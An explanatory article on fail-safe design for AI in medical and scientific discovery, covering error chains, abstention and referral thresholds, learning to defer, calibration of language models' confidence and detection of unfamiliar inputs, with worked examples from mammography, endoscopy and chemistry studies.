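# Fail-safe design for AI in scientific and medical discovery, with red teaming, audits and real-world validation

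## What it means for a wrong suggestion to fail safely

Artificial intelligence (AI) models now take part in most stages of scientific and medical work. They mark suspicious areas on X-ray images, estimate which hospital patients are developing infections, rank molecules as possible drugs, identify materials from measurements and write procedures for laboratory robots. Some of their suggestions are wrong. Fail-safe design means arranging the equipment, rules and people around a component so that when it errs or stops, the system moves to a condition that causes no serious harm. The idea long predates AI. An electrical fuse melts before the wiring catches fire, and a train brakes when its driver lets go of the handle. Three practices test whether such a design works for an AI model. Red teaming is a deliberate search for inputs or situations that make the system fail. In an audit, someone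 able to report unwelcome findings examines a system, its records or its claims against stated criteria. Validation measures how the system performs on real cases, both before and after people come to rely on it.

### From a wrong output to harm

Suppose a breast-screening model gives a low score to a mammogram that shows a tumour. Because of the score, the clinic has one radiologist read the image instead of two. The radiologist trusts the score and passes the image, and the clinic sends the woman a letter saying that all is well. A second radiologist could have caught the error, and so could the first by reading the image before seeing the score. Once the letter has gone out, only a symptom or the next screening round will reveal the tumour. If a symptom reveals it first, it is an interval cancer, which Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity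 comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, define as a cancer that screening did not detect and that is found between two rounds or within two years of the last one.

In a chemistry laboratory, a model analyses a powder's X-ray scattering pattern and reports a compound that nobody has made before, but the powder is a mixture of two known compounds. The laboratory publishes the claim, other groups spend months trying to use the material, and the false entry reaches the developers of later models through a database. A chemist could have stopped the claim by comparing the pattern with those of known compounds or by taking a different kind of measurement, and so could a journal's referee. A retraction limits further damage, but the other groups have already lost months of work.

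An unsafe heating step leaves much less time to catch the error. If a language model writes a procedure in which a robot seals a solvent in a glass vessel and heats it far above its boiling point, pressure could burst the vessel within minutes. A program that compares each plan with the solvent's properties could block the step. A heater with a fixed upper limit would never reach that temperature, and a relief valve would let the pressure out. A chemist who reads the log the next morning would be too late to prevent the accident.

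The output doesn't hurt anyone by itself in any of these cases. The Johner Institute's *Hazard and hazardous situation*, a guide for makers of medical devices, likewise treats incorrect information as a link in a chain of causes that can end in harm. A designer can try to prevent that harm by interrupting the chain.

### Error, harm, safe state and silent failure

The vocabulary for such chains is unsettled, even within one medical specialty. Bakhtiari (2025), in *Fault, error, and failure*, compared guidance documents in radiation oncology. One treats a fault as the start of the trouble, another treats it as the end state, and a third uses "error" and "failure" interchangeably. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis and colleagues, 2004) provides the scheme that best suits AI suggestions. A failure occurs when the delivered service departs from correct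 service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. These definitions apply separately at each level of a system. A component that delivers a wrong result has failed, but within the larger system that result is still only an error. For example, a model that misses a tumour has failed, but the screening programme has not failed until the woman receives a letter wrongly giving her the all-clear. Fail-safe design is meant to keep the first failure from leading to the second.

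A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as the pressure in a sealed vessel. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines harm narrowly as injury or damage to health, property or the environment. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, counts any unwanted outcome as a harm once its severity passes a threshold. This wider definition fits science better, because the usual damage there is wasted work and a false record. Varshney also distinguishes risk from epistemic uncertainty, both of which a designer has to reduce. Risk is the expected severity of harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of those probabilities, as with a kind of patient who never appeared in the training data. A good average score on test data gives no information about this uncertainty.

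A safe state is the condition a system falls back to after a failure, such as referral to a doctor or a cooled and closed reactor. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) requires only that the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk" in this state, so some risk may remain. Whether a state is safe also depends on the surroundings. For example, a car that pulls over after a fault is in a safe state only if the traffic behind it can adapt.

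Wrong suggestions are often hard to detect, unlike the excess current that blows a fuse. A silent failure is an error that produces a normal-looking output and so triggers no response. (Avizienis and colleagues call this an unsignaled failure and use "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all.) In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, a study of past mammograms, 26 of 1,254 cancers received the lowest of ten malignancy scores, the same score as 3,023 examinations without cancer. Software checks can miss such errors as easily as people do. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), language models translated planning problems into a formal language that a program can process. Every wrong translation by the two hosted models ran without errors but encoded the wrong problem. On a separate set of constraint problems, 39.1% of the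 failures still produced a result.

Users do not reliably signal that something has gone wrong either. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analysed 100,000 conversations with chatbots and found that in 79% of the failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Some of those users may have noticed the problem and left, so the figure does not measure how many were fooled. When Potts and Sudhof replaced the original answers, from 2024, with answers from three current models, failures became much rarer, but the great majority of those that remained were still invisible. In agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps, an early silent error can spread to later steps. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of clinical AI, gives the example of a mistake about a patient's identity that affects every later action, and treats whether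 an agent "fails detectably and recoverably" as the central question.

### Fail-safe and its neighbours

An accurate AI model can still be unsafe, because accuracy doesn't measure where the model's errors fall or what their consequences are. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares an older and a newer version of one mammography model. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%, but there was no measurable improvement for interval cancers, which screening had missed (44.5%, against 45.0% for the older version).

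Robustness is steady accuracy under a known range of disturbances, such as blur or noise in an image. A robust model can still be given a case of a disease that was not in its training data, and robustness does not determine how the system should handle that case.

In the automotive taxonomy, a fail-safe system responds to a fault by giving up its function and moving to a defined condition. A fail-degraded system keeps working at reduced performance, and a fail-operational one keeps working at full performance. A part can have a different label from the whole system. In the taxonomy's example of a car with two electric steering motors, motor A is fail-safe if it goes slack when it detects a fault. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if motor B is strong enough alone, and fail-degraded if B can steer only more weakly. A screening clinic's response to losing a model also depends on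 the rest of the system. If two radiologists read every image and the model adds a third opinion, the clinic keeps its normal standard when the model is switched off. But if the model has replaced one of the radiologists, switching it off leaves a single reader, and the clinic needs a plan for finding another.

Fail-safe design against accidents does not provide security against people who want the system to fail, and it can even help them. An attacker who can make a model decline every scan can shut down the service without causing a single wrong diagnosis. In the automotive taxonomy, a system is "fail-safe" only with respect to a stated combination of faults, and one uncovered combination makes the label false for the system as a whole. Nobody can list all the combinations for a learned model, so a claim that a medical or laboratory system is fail-safe means little without a list of the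 errors it covers.

### Four strategies from safety engineering

Varshney takes four strategies from general safety engineering and applies them to machine learning. The first, inherently safe design, removes a hazard instead of controlling it, such as by filling an airship with a gas other than hydrogen. An automated laboratory can do this by stocking only substances and quantities that cannot react dangerously, whatever procedure a model writes. A medical system can do it by giving the model no power to dismiss a case. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the model's result, and a high score could send an examination to a joint review even if neither had selected it. Radiologists therefore could not dismiss a finding because of a low score, but the high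 scores led to extra reviews. For machine learning, Varshney proposes using models that people can interpret and removing input features that do not cause the outcome. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, warn that an explanation fitted afterwards to an opaque model does not count as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule that produced the prediction.

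Safety reserves leave room between the load a system should face and the load it can bear. If a reaction vessel withstands 200 °C and the laboratory caps every plan at 120 °C, the safety margin is 80 degrees and the safety factor is about 1.7. For a model, the unknown load is the set of conditions it will meet. Varshney proposes choosing the model h with the smallest worst-case value of R(h, θ) / R\*(θ), where θ stands for the unknown conditions, R(h, θ) for the model's expected loss under them, and R\*(θ) for the loss of the best model for those conditions.

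Suppose the best possible diagnostic models would err in 2% of cases at a city hospital and 6% at a rural one. Model A errs in 2% of city cases and 15% of rural cases, and model B in 4% and 7%. If nine patients in ten go to the city hospital, A has the lower average error rate, 3.3% against 4.3%. But A's error rate is at worst 2.5 times the best possible (15/6), while B's is at worst twice the best possible (4/2), so the reserve favours B. Choosing B over A doubles the error rate for city patients, and someone has to be willing to defend that choice.

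Safe fail means that the system stays safe when it fails at its task. Varshney's examples are fuses, boiler safety valves and the train driver's handle known as a dead man's switch. Machine learning systems usually do this by abstaining, which means that the model gives no answer and passes the case to a person. For example, a radiologist gets the unclear scan, or a chemist gets a scattering pattern marked "unidentified" instead of the nearest match. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that this works only when there is time for a person to take over. When there are only milliseconds to act, the system can only stop in some reasonable way.

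Procedural safeguards, such as training, warnings and audits, lie outside the core design. A hospital can train its radiologists on the kinds of tumour a model tends to miss, and a laboratory can require a second chemist to sign every procedure that involves heat or pressure.

The strategies differ in how well they cope with silent failure. A fuse or an abstaining model works only if something detects the fault. A dead man's switch instead lets the train run only while a signal keeps arriving. Rules that hold back a result until someone confirms it work the same way, so they also catch errors that nobody noticed. Inherently safe design and reserves need no detection, and they should be the first choice wherever a task allows them. Diagnosis often does not, because the disease is a hazard that no designer can remove.

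### Why doing nothing is not always safe

"No action" is not a safe state for every system. If a model that monitors patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which hours matter, withholds an alert because its prediction is uncertain, the nurse sees what she would see if the patient were well. The automotive taxonomy notes that sudden silence is informative when a system must be continuously active, whereas rarely used systems, such as a car's stability control, commonly need a light to show that they have shut down. A sepsis alarm is also rarely used, so its safe state is a visible notice that the patient has not been assessed, together with the ordinary bedside checks that the ward would run without a model.

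If a model wrongly predicts that a drug candidate is toxic and removes it from the list, nobody tests the molecule, and the error may never come to light. Discarding flagged molecules protects patients from toxic drugs but also deprives patients of drugs that would have helped them. A better fallback is to move the molecule down the list instead of deleting it, and to test a small random sample of the rejects to measure how often the model is wrong.

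Stopping a reaction halfway can be more dangerous than letting it finish. If a robot cuts all power during a heat-producing reaction, the stirrer and cooling stop too, and the heat stays in the vessel. It may be safer for the robot to stop adding reagent but keep stirring and cooling. The National Academies make a similar point about self-driving cars, which should slow down and gather more information when they cannot identify an object ahead. The safe response depends on what nearby people and machines will do next, so designers have to define it for each task.

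### Counting errors

Choosing among fallbacks requires a way to count different kinds of errors. The table below uses real counts from the Norwegian mammography study. The top score of 10 means "flagged", and any lower score means "not flagged".

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,002 | 1,153 | 2,155 |
| Not flagged | 252 | 11,489 | 11,741 |
| Total | 1,254 | 12,642 | 13,896 |

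Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the model flags, here 1,002 of 1,254 (79.9%). Specificity is the share of examinations without cancer that it leaves unflagged, here 11,489 of 12,642 (90.9%). A doctor looking at a flagged image needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged examinations that show cancer, here 1,002 of 2,155 (46.5%). The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged examinations that are free of cancer, here 97.9%.

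Predictive values depend on how common the disease is, and the Norwegian researchers deliberately raised the share of cancers in their sample to about 9%. Real screening finds far fewer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives 6.1 detected cancers per 1,000 women for the AI-supported group in the interim analysis of a large Swedish trial. With the same sensitivity and specificity, in a group of 10,000 women with 61 cancers, the model would flag 49 of the cancers and about 906 women without cancer, so the positive predictive value would drop from 46.5% to about 5%. A model that always output "no cancer" would miss all 61 cancers but still be right in 99.4% of cases, against 90.8% for the real model, so overall accuracy is close to useless as a measure of safety when the dangerous condition is rare.

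In the Swedish trial, radiologists still decided which women to recall after the AI had scored their mammograms. The clinics recalled 2.2% of women in the AI-supported group, and a little over a quarter of those recalled had cancer. False alarms still cause harm, which *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes as anxiety and unnecessary invasive procedures.

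A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with a probability of 0.99, for example, 99% should be correct. Calibration lets a designer set a confidence threshold for passing cases to a person, but a calibrated model can still be uninformative. A model that gave every woman in the example a 0.61% chance of cancer would be perfectly calibrated but would not separate women at higher risk from those at lower risk.

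### How large the gap is

The National Academies put the best accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, at 97.0%, which is an error rate of 3%. They put the common requirement for safety-critical systems, such as aircraft and nuclear reactors, at one error in a billion, a rate 30 million times lower. The committee concluded that existing machine learning methods cannot close this gap alone, and that engineers must instead build systems that meet the target even though their components do not.

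Part of the gap comes from what each field measures. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) quotes Thomas Dietterich, a member of the committee, who says that machine learning researchers have generally looked at average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. The comparison is also rough, because the ImageNet figure comes from a 2019 paper, the report describes the field as of the end of 2024, and errors per image are a different unit from the failures per hour of operation that safety standards often use. These differences alone do not close the gap, since a model with a tenth of the errors would still miss the standard by a factor of three million.

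Layers of checking help more. If a model errs in 3% of cases and two checks each miss 1% of its errors, three errors per million cases get through. This optimistically assumes that the checks fail independently, and the error rate is still 3,000 times the target.

Medicine has never met a standard of one failure in a billion. In the Norwegian study, the first radiologist to read each image found 68.6% of the cancers, and the model, set to the same specificity, found 68.3%. No screening programme could run if its readers had to be 99.9999999% reliable. The National Academies themselves hold that tolerable risk depends on context and that engineers, companies, regulators and the public must decide it together. The chemical industry's standards are a reasonable starting point for a robot that heats sealed vessels, because valves and temperature limits can supply much of the reliability that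 the model lacks. It is fairer to compare the errors of a model that reads mammograms with those the same clinic would make without it.

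## Declining to answer when the model is unsure

In selective prediction, a model answers only when some measure of its confidence passes a threshold, and otherwise abstains. A clinic can then use the model's reading for some images and a radiologist's for the rest. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to papers from 1970 and separates two reasons for abstaining. A case is ambiguous if the model cannot reliably infer the answer from the input. For example, some benign and malignant lumps look the same on a mammogram, and more training data will not fix that because the image lacks the information. A case is novel if it differs too much from the training data. Detecting novel cases requires methods other than a confidence threshold, because the model's confidence can be high on them too.

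### Coverage and error

Coverage is the share of cases that the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose a model errs on 80 of 1,000 scans. If it abstains on the 300 scans where its confidence is lowest, it might err on only 14 of the other 700. Coverage is then 70%, and selective risk has dropped from 8% to 2%. A radiologist now has to read the 300 scans, including the 66 that the model would have gotten wrong, and whether the patients benefit depends on how well the radiologist reads them.

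If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the 700 answers would contain about 56 errors, still an error rate of 8%. Abstention therefore helps only to the extent that wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones. This ranking is distinct from calibration. A model that gave every right answer 99% and every wrong answer 98% would be badly calibrated if it erred often, but a threshold of 98.5% would catch all its errors. Recalibration usually changes the confidence values but keeps the answers in the same order, so it cannot correct a poor ranking.

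### What a referral has to be worth

The right threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with a referral. Chow's rule is to take whichever action has the lowest expected loss. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two classes, with a loss of 1 for every error and c for every abstention. The model should answer only if the probability of one class is above 1 − c. With c = 0.2, for example, that probability must be above 80%.

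In medicine, a missed disease and a false alarm rarely do equal harm. Suppose that a missed cancer carries a penalty of 100, a false alarm 5, a referral to a radiologist 1 and a correct answer 0. If the probability of cancer is p, the expected penalty is 100p for clearing the patient, 5(1 − p) for treating her as positive and 1 for referring her. Clearing her has a lower expected penalty than referral when 100p < 1, or p is below 1%. Treating her as positive has a lower one than referral when 5(1 − p) < 1, or p is above 80%. The model should therefore refer patients whose risk is between 1% and 80% to the radiologist.

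| Risk of cancer | Clear | Treat as positive | Refer | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 4.98 | 1 | Clear |
| 3% | 3 | 4.85 | 1 | Refer |
| 50% | 50 | 2.5 | 1 | Refer |
| 90% | 90 | 0.5 | 1 | Treat as positive |

The model should refer a patient whose risk of cancer is 3%, even though its confidence that she has no cancer is 97%. A single confidence threshold for both "cancer" and "no cancer" would get this case wrong. Referral is worth offering only if the loss assigned to it is below about 4.8 units (100 × 5 / 105). Above that, the two thresholds cross, and the model should answer every case.

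These costs are invented, and someone has to justify the real ones. One way to check them is to compare them with the costs that current practice implies. At the Swedish trial's rate of 6.1 detected cancers per 1,000 women, clearing every woman without reading her images would cost 0.61 units per woman, less than the 1 unit for a radiologist's reading. A programme that has a radiologist read every image therefore treats a missed cancer as at least 164 times as costly as a reading.

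Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities, though only near the thresholds. If a patient's true risk is 0.6% and the model estimates 0.2%, the decision is the same. If her true risk is 3% and the model estimates 0.6%, the clinic clears her when it should have referred her, and the expected cost triples. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work in which the rule performed poorly when the probability estimates had significant errors.

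### When the person is more likely to be right

The calculation above assumes that the radiologist never errs. Suppose instead that she misses a fifth of the cancers referred to her but raises no false alarms. A referral then costs 1 + 20p. The threshold for clearing a patient rises only from 1% to 1.25%, but the threshold for treating a patient as positive falls from 80% to 16%. For a woman with a 50% risk, ordering further tests at once is better than referring her to someone who would miss one cancer in five.

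In learning to defer, the system estimates from data when a person will do better. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) trains a classifier together with a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the expert answers, on cases that include samples of the expert's decisions. The expert may also have information that the model lacks, for instance because privacy rules keep it out of the training data, and the rejector must estimate when that information matters without access to it. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) applies the idea to antibiotic prescribing. The model can choose a drug or defer to the doctor. Deferring gives it the reward for the doctor's prescription plus a small bonus, and the size of the bonus controls how often it defers. The trained model chose the drug itself in the cases where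 clinicians did worst.

For years, most tests of learning to defer used simulated experts. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays, covering 14 possible findings. The AI alone was right on 92.0% of findings, the radiologists alone on 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI assistance on 92.3%. The classic form of learning to defer, which chooses between the AI and an unaided radiologist, reached 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. A version with a third option, a radiologist who also sees the AI's output, reached 97.5% while sending 38% of cases to a person.

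This large gain probably did not come from recognising difficult images, because a rejector that received only the name of the finding also reached 97.5%. That rejector could learn only which reader was best for each finding, which a hospital could write down as a fixed list. Because no radiologist had read enough of the images, Sun and colleagues pooled up to ten radiologists into one composite reader, so the result doesn't show that a system can learn an individual doctor's strengths.

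### Why the weaker mammography model cleared more women

A common measure of a screening model's performance is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a random image with cancer higher than a random image without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed that AUC can mislead a hospital that wants a model to clear women without a radiologist's review.

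In the Safety-Aware Receiver Operating Characteristic (SA-ROC) method, the clinic sets two targets, a minimum negative predictive value for clearing a case and a minimum positive predictive value for escalating one. A program then searches the scores in a local dataset for the highest cut-off below which the first target holds and the lowest cut-off above which the second holds. The model acts alone on cases outside these cut-offs. Cases between them fall in a "gray zone" and go to a radiologist.

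Kim and colleagues applied the method to two commercial products cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, using 1,000 screening mammograms, 400 of them with cancer. The first product had an AUC of 0.928 and the second 0.882. With both targets at 100%, so that the cleared group could contain no cancers, the first product cleared 167 cases (16.7%) and the second, despite its lower AUC, cleared 290 (29.0%). The advantage reversed at targets below about 95%, where the first product's gray zone shrank faster.

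The reversal comes from the shape of the score distributions. At a target of 100%, a model can clear only the images that score below the lowest-scoring cancer, so a single badly scored cancer can greatly shrink the cleared group. That cancer has little effect on AUC, which averages over all pairs of one cancer and one cancer-free image. For example, in a set of ten cancers and ten cancer-free images, model A might score nine cancers above every cancer-free image but the tenth above only two of them. The cancer scores higher in 92 of the 100 pairs, so the AUC is 0.92, but A can clear only two images. Model B might score all ten cancers above the same five cancer-free images, with the cancer scoring higher in 35 of the remaining 50 pairs. Its AUC is only 0.85, but it can clear five images.

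Simulations by Kim and colleagues show the same effect at equal AUC. They measured the gray zone by multiplying the share of cancer-free cases that the model could not clear by the share of cancers that it could not escalate. Two simulated models both had an AUC of 0.960, but the gray zone was 0.709 when the scores for cancer and cancer-free cases were widely spread and overlapped, and 0.344 when they were narrowly spread and well separated.

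Kim and colleagues also compared the products with the radiologists who had first read the images. The radiologists were least accurate on the cases that the models would have cleared, because they often flagged these as suspicious. Clearing such cases automatically might spare some women a needless recall. But the comparison favors the models. The 100% zone was defined to contain no cancers, so a model could not err there, while a radiologist could still raise a false alarm.

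### How safe a "100% safe" zone is

The true miss rate can be above zero even when no cancers are found among 290 cleared cases. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no misses in 290 cases is (1 − r)^290, which drops to 5% when r is about 1%. The rule of three approximates this rate by dividing 3 by the number of cases, which gives 1.8% for the 167 cases that the other product cleared.

The rule of three assumes that the cut-off was fixed in advance. Kim and colleagues chose theirs using the same 1,000 mammograms, so even a worthless model would have had zero misses below its cut-off, though it would have cleared very few cases. A cut-off chosen this way sits just below the lowest-scoring known cancer, leaving no margin. If future cancers resemble the 400 in the sample, each new one has a 1 in 401 chance of scoring below all of them and being missed. The danger grows when a hospital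 compares several products on the same cases and keeps the one with the fewest misses. If ten models each truly missed 1% of cancers, and their errors were independent, there would be about a 43% chance that at least one had no misses in 290 cases.

Kim and colleagues resampled their own cases 2,000 times to estimate the uncertainty, which gave a 95% interval of 87 to 150 for the difference of 123 cleared cases between the products. But resampling cannot produce a cancer with a lower score than any in the original data, which is the kind of cancer that matters here. The researchers acknowledge that cut-offs near 100% rest on very few cases and may be unstable, and suggest that future versions could set them with conformal prediction, a family of methods with statistical guarantees for finite samples.

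Targets also have to suit how common cancer is. One example policy for high-volume screening requires a negative predictive value of at least 99%. That is demanding in a sample where 40% of the women have cancer, but an ordinary screening programme could meet it by clearing every woman without reading any scans. A limit on the share of cancers that the model may clear would be a better target, since it doesn't become easier to meet as the disease gets rarer. The second product looks good by that measure. In the earlier example of 10,000 women with 61 cancers, it would clear about 4,800 women and miss an expected 0.15 cancers, provided that the scores behave as they did in the sample. A hospital with different scanners or patients would have to check that assumption first.

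### Confident and still wrong in endoscopy

In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested abstention on images that differed from the training data. They trained five neural networks to tell abnormal findings, such as polyps and inflammation, from normal tissue in images of the digestive tract. The 837 training images all had the same resolution, and the 5,909 test images had other resolutions. The researchers measured uncertainty as the entropy −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the networks' average probability of an abnormality. The entropy is 1 when p is 0.5 and about 0.08 when p is 0.01 or 0.99.

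| Coverage | Images answered | Images referred | Accuracy of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,909 | 0 | 0.683 |
| 75% | 4,432 | 1,477 | 0.727 |
| 50% | 2,954 | 2,955 | 0.775 |
| 25% | 1,477 | 4,432 | 0.852 |

Most of the improvement came from normal images. Specificity rose from 0.845 on all images to 0.985 on the most confident quarter, so false alarms became rare. Sensitivity rose only from 0.461 to 0.611, so the networks still missed 39% of the abnormal images in that quarter.

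Abstention does not seem to sort out the confident normal cases reliably, although Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues conclude that it does. Their rates imply that the confident quarter contained about 525 abnormal images, of which the networks missed about 204. About 18% of the roughly 1,140 images that the networks confidently called normal were therefore abnormal. In the cost example above, a patient could be cleared only if the risk was below 1%. The confident "abnormal" answers were much more trustworthy, at about 96% correct with only about 14 false alarms, so a clinic could use the networks to move patients up the queue but not to send them home.

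The uncertainty measure did sort some cases sensibly. Mild ulcerative colitis, which experts also find hard to grade, had the highest entropy, and severe inflammation of the oesophagus had the lowest. When training and test images came from a random split of the same collection, the most confident quarter contained no errors, but the networks were already 97% accurate on that split, so there was little need for abstention. Recalibration on the new kinds of image cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.172 to 0.036, but the AUC stayed at 0.723 because the order of the cases did not change.

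### The stated confidence of language models

A language model can give a number for its confidence along with its answer, and this number can be used to decide when it should decline to answer, even if the developer keeps the model's internal probabilities private. A common objection is that language models are often confidently wrong. In *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults*, Socrates, Wright and colleagues (2025) found good evidence of this in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They asked it which of 626 medications taken by 92 older emergency patients doctors should consider stopping. Only 47% of its recommendations to stop a drug were correct, and in one case it suggested stopping a blood thinner in a patient with a recent clot.

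Socrates and colleagues first asked the model for its confidence, then tried asking each question five times and weighting the answers by their stated confidence. The second method worked better, but abstention still helped only a little. Confidence never fell below 54.5%, even for wrong recommendations, so a threshold of 50% would never have sent a case to a doctor.

Newer models' stated confidence matches their accuracy more closely. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, tested six models on 2,000 medical exam questions and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap was 0.127 for GPT-4o, 0.063 for GPT-5 and 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 was slightly underconfident on 500 questions from the same collection,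 while the GPT-4o models were overconfident.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 non-medical questions, some of them unanswerable without having been at a particular place. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% scores 0.1875, and lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser.

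So the objection no longer holds for language models in general, but a user still cannot assume that a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. In a chart-reading test in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6-sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. The gap between confidence and accuracy also varies by topic. Averaged over the models that Boie and colleagues tested, it was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. When Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the correct option with "insufficient information", some models kept choosing a wrong answer with high confidence. Few developers of medical applications would notice such differences, since only a minority of studies report calibration, according to the review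 *Large language models in healthcare*.

The weakest results come from models that read medical images. Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, asked eight openly available models, all much smaller than the leading commercial ones, whether brain scans showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. On scans from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, no confidence threshold kept any model's error rate on the scans it answered to 5% or less, even when the researchers chose the threshold with hindsight. With a limit of 10%, Gemma-4-12B could answer 24% of the scans, and no other model more than 2.5%.

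Gemma's confidence depended on which answer it gave and carried almost no information about whether that answer was correct. Its average confidence was 0.969 when it correctly reported an abnormality and 0.970 when it incorrectly reported one. For "no abnormality", it was 0.905 whether the answer was right or wrong. Testing on the wrong population can hide this problem completely. InternVL2.5-8B met the 5% limit on healthy volunteers' scans without abstaining, because it rarely reports abnormalities, but it missed 58% of the abnormalities in patients' scans.

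Training can make a model's stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) trained two models that answer questions about medical images to state a confidence that tracks how likely they are to be right. On one set of questions, this separation improved, although calibration got slightly worse. MedGemma gave a recommendation in about 74 of every 100 cases in that set, and 71 of those recommendations were correct. Qwen2-VL had a similar error rate, with 45 correct out of 47, but it left more than half of the cases for a doctor.

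## Detecting cases the model was not built for

A confidence threshold can catch ambiguous cases, but it gives much weaker protection against unfamiliar ones. Suppose a model has learned to tell harmless moles from melanomas. If a mole has features of both, the model will probably put the risk of melanoma near 50%. If the image shows a fungal infection, which the model never saw in training, it still has to divide 100% between "harmless" and "melanoma". Nothing in its training favours an even split, so it may be confident enough in one of the two labels to pass the threshold.

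Suppose a toy model uses only the width x of the mark in millimetres and computes the probability of melanoma as 1 / (1 + e^(−2(x − 5))). The moles in its training data were 3 to 7 mm wide. The probability is 50% at 5 mm and 98% at 7 mm. For an infected patch 12 mm wide, it is 99.9999%, even though the patch is not melanoma. The model's confidence depends on the distance from the 5 mm boundary between the two classes, and an unfamiliar input can lie very far from it.

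Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that most detectors of unfamiliar inputs do not directly test whether an input is unfamiliar. Some use the model's uncertainty, which reflects doubt about which known label applies, not whether any of them does. Others compare the model's internal features for a new input with those for the training data, but a model learns only the features that help to separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped, and a standard distance measure detected the dogs with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

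Proposals for hospitals still rely on uncertainty. *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (Kelly, 2026) recommends predictive entropy, the measure used in the endoscopy study, for identifying patients unlike those in the training data. It also calls for evidence that uncertainty rises on such patients, which answers part of the objection. But a hospital can collect that evidence only for the kinds of unfamiliar patients it has thought of. Li and colleagues also found that the features that best detected one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

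### The applicability domain of a chemical model

Chemists usually judge the input separately from the model's confidence. A model's applicability domain is the range of inputs for which tests have shown its predictions to be reliable. In practice, chemists approximate it by similarity to the training compounds. A program turns each molecule into a fingerprint, a list of the small structural fragments it contains. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of fragments they share divided by the number that occur in either. If one molecule has 40 fragments, another has 50 and they share 30, the similarity is 30/60, or 0.5. Under a simple rule, chemists accept a prediction only if the molecule's similarity to at least one training compound exceeds some threshold, such as 0.35.

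Other rules use distances between compounds' calculated properties. *PGFS++* (2026), which describes a molecule generator, uses 24 properties and averages a new compound's distance to the 27 nearest of 775 training compounds. The compound is outside the domain if this distance is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the training compounds' average. About 6% of the training compounds are also outside the domain by this rule. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026), a chemistry software library, offers 11 ways to define the domain.

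The number of cases that count as inside a model's domain can depend heavily on the similarity threshold. *QSAR-Guided Generative Framework for the Discovery of Synthetically Viable Odorants* (Pearce and Ibrahim, 2025) used AI to design fragrance molecules and kept 18,992 that a model rated more than 99% likely to have an odour. At a threshold of 0.25, 93.0% of them were inside the domain, but at 0.40 only 55.7% were. A second estimate of the odour probability could not have replaced the similarity check, because its averages inside and outside the domain were close (0.818 and 0.777 at a threshold of 0.35).

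On average, predictions are more accurate for molecules that are similar to the training data. *ToxLens* (2026) sorted test molecules into quarters by their similarity to the training set, and the mean AUC for predicting toxicity rose from 0.77 in the least similar quarter to 0.86 in the most similar. The increase varied by type of toxicity. The AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.96 for one hormone-receptor test but hardly changed for a standard test of mutations.

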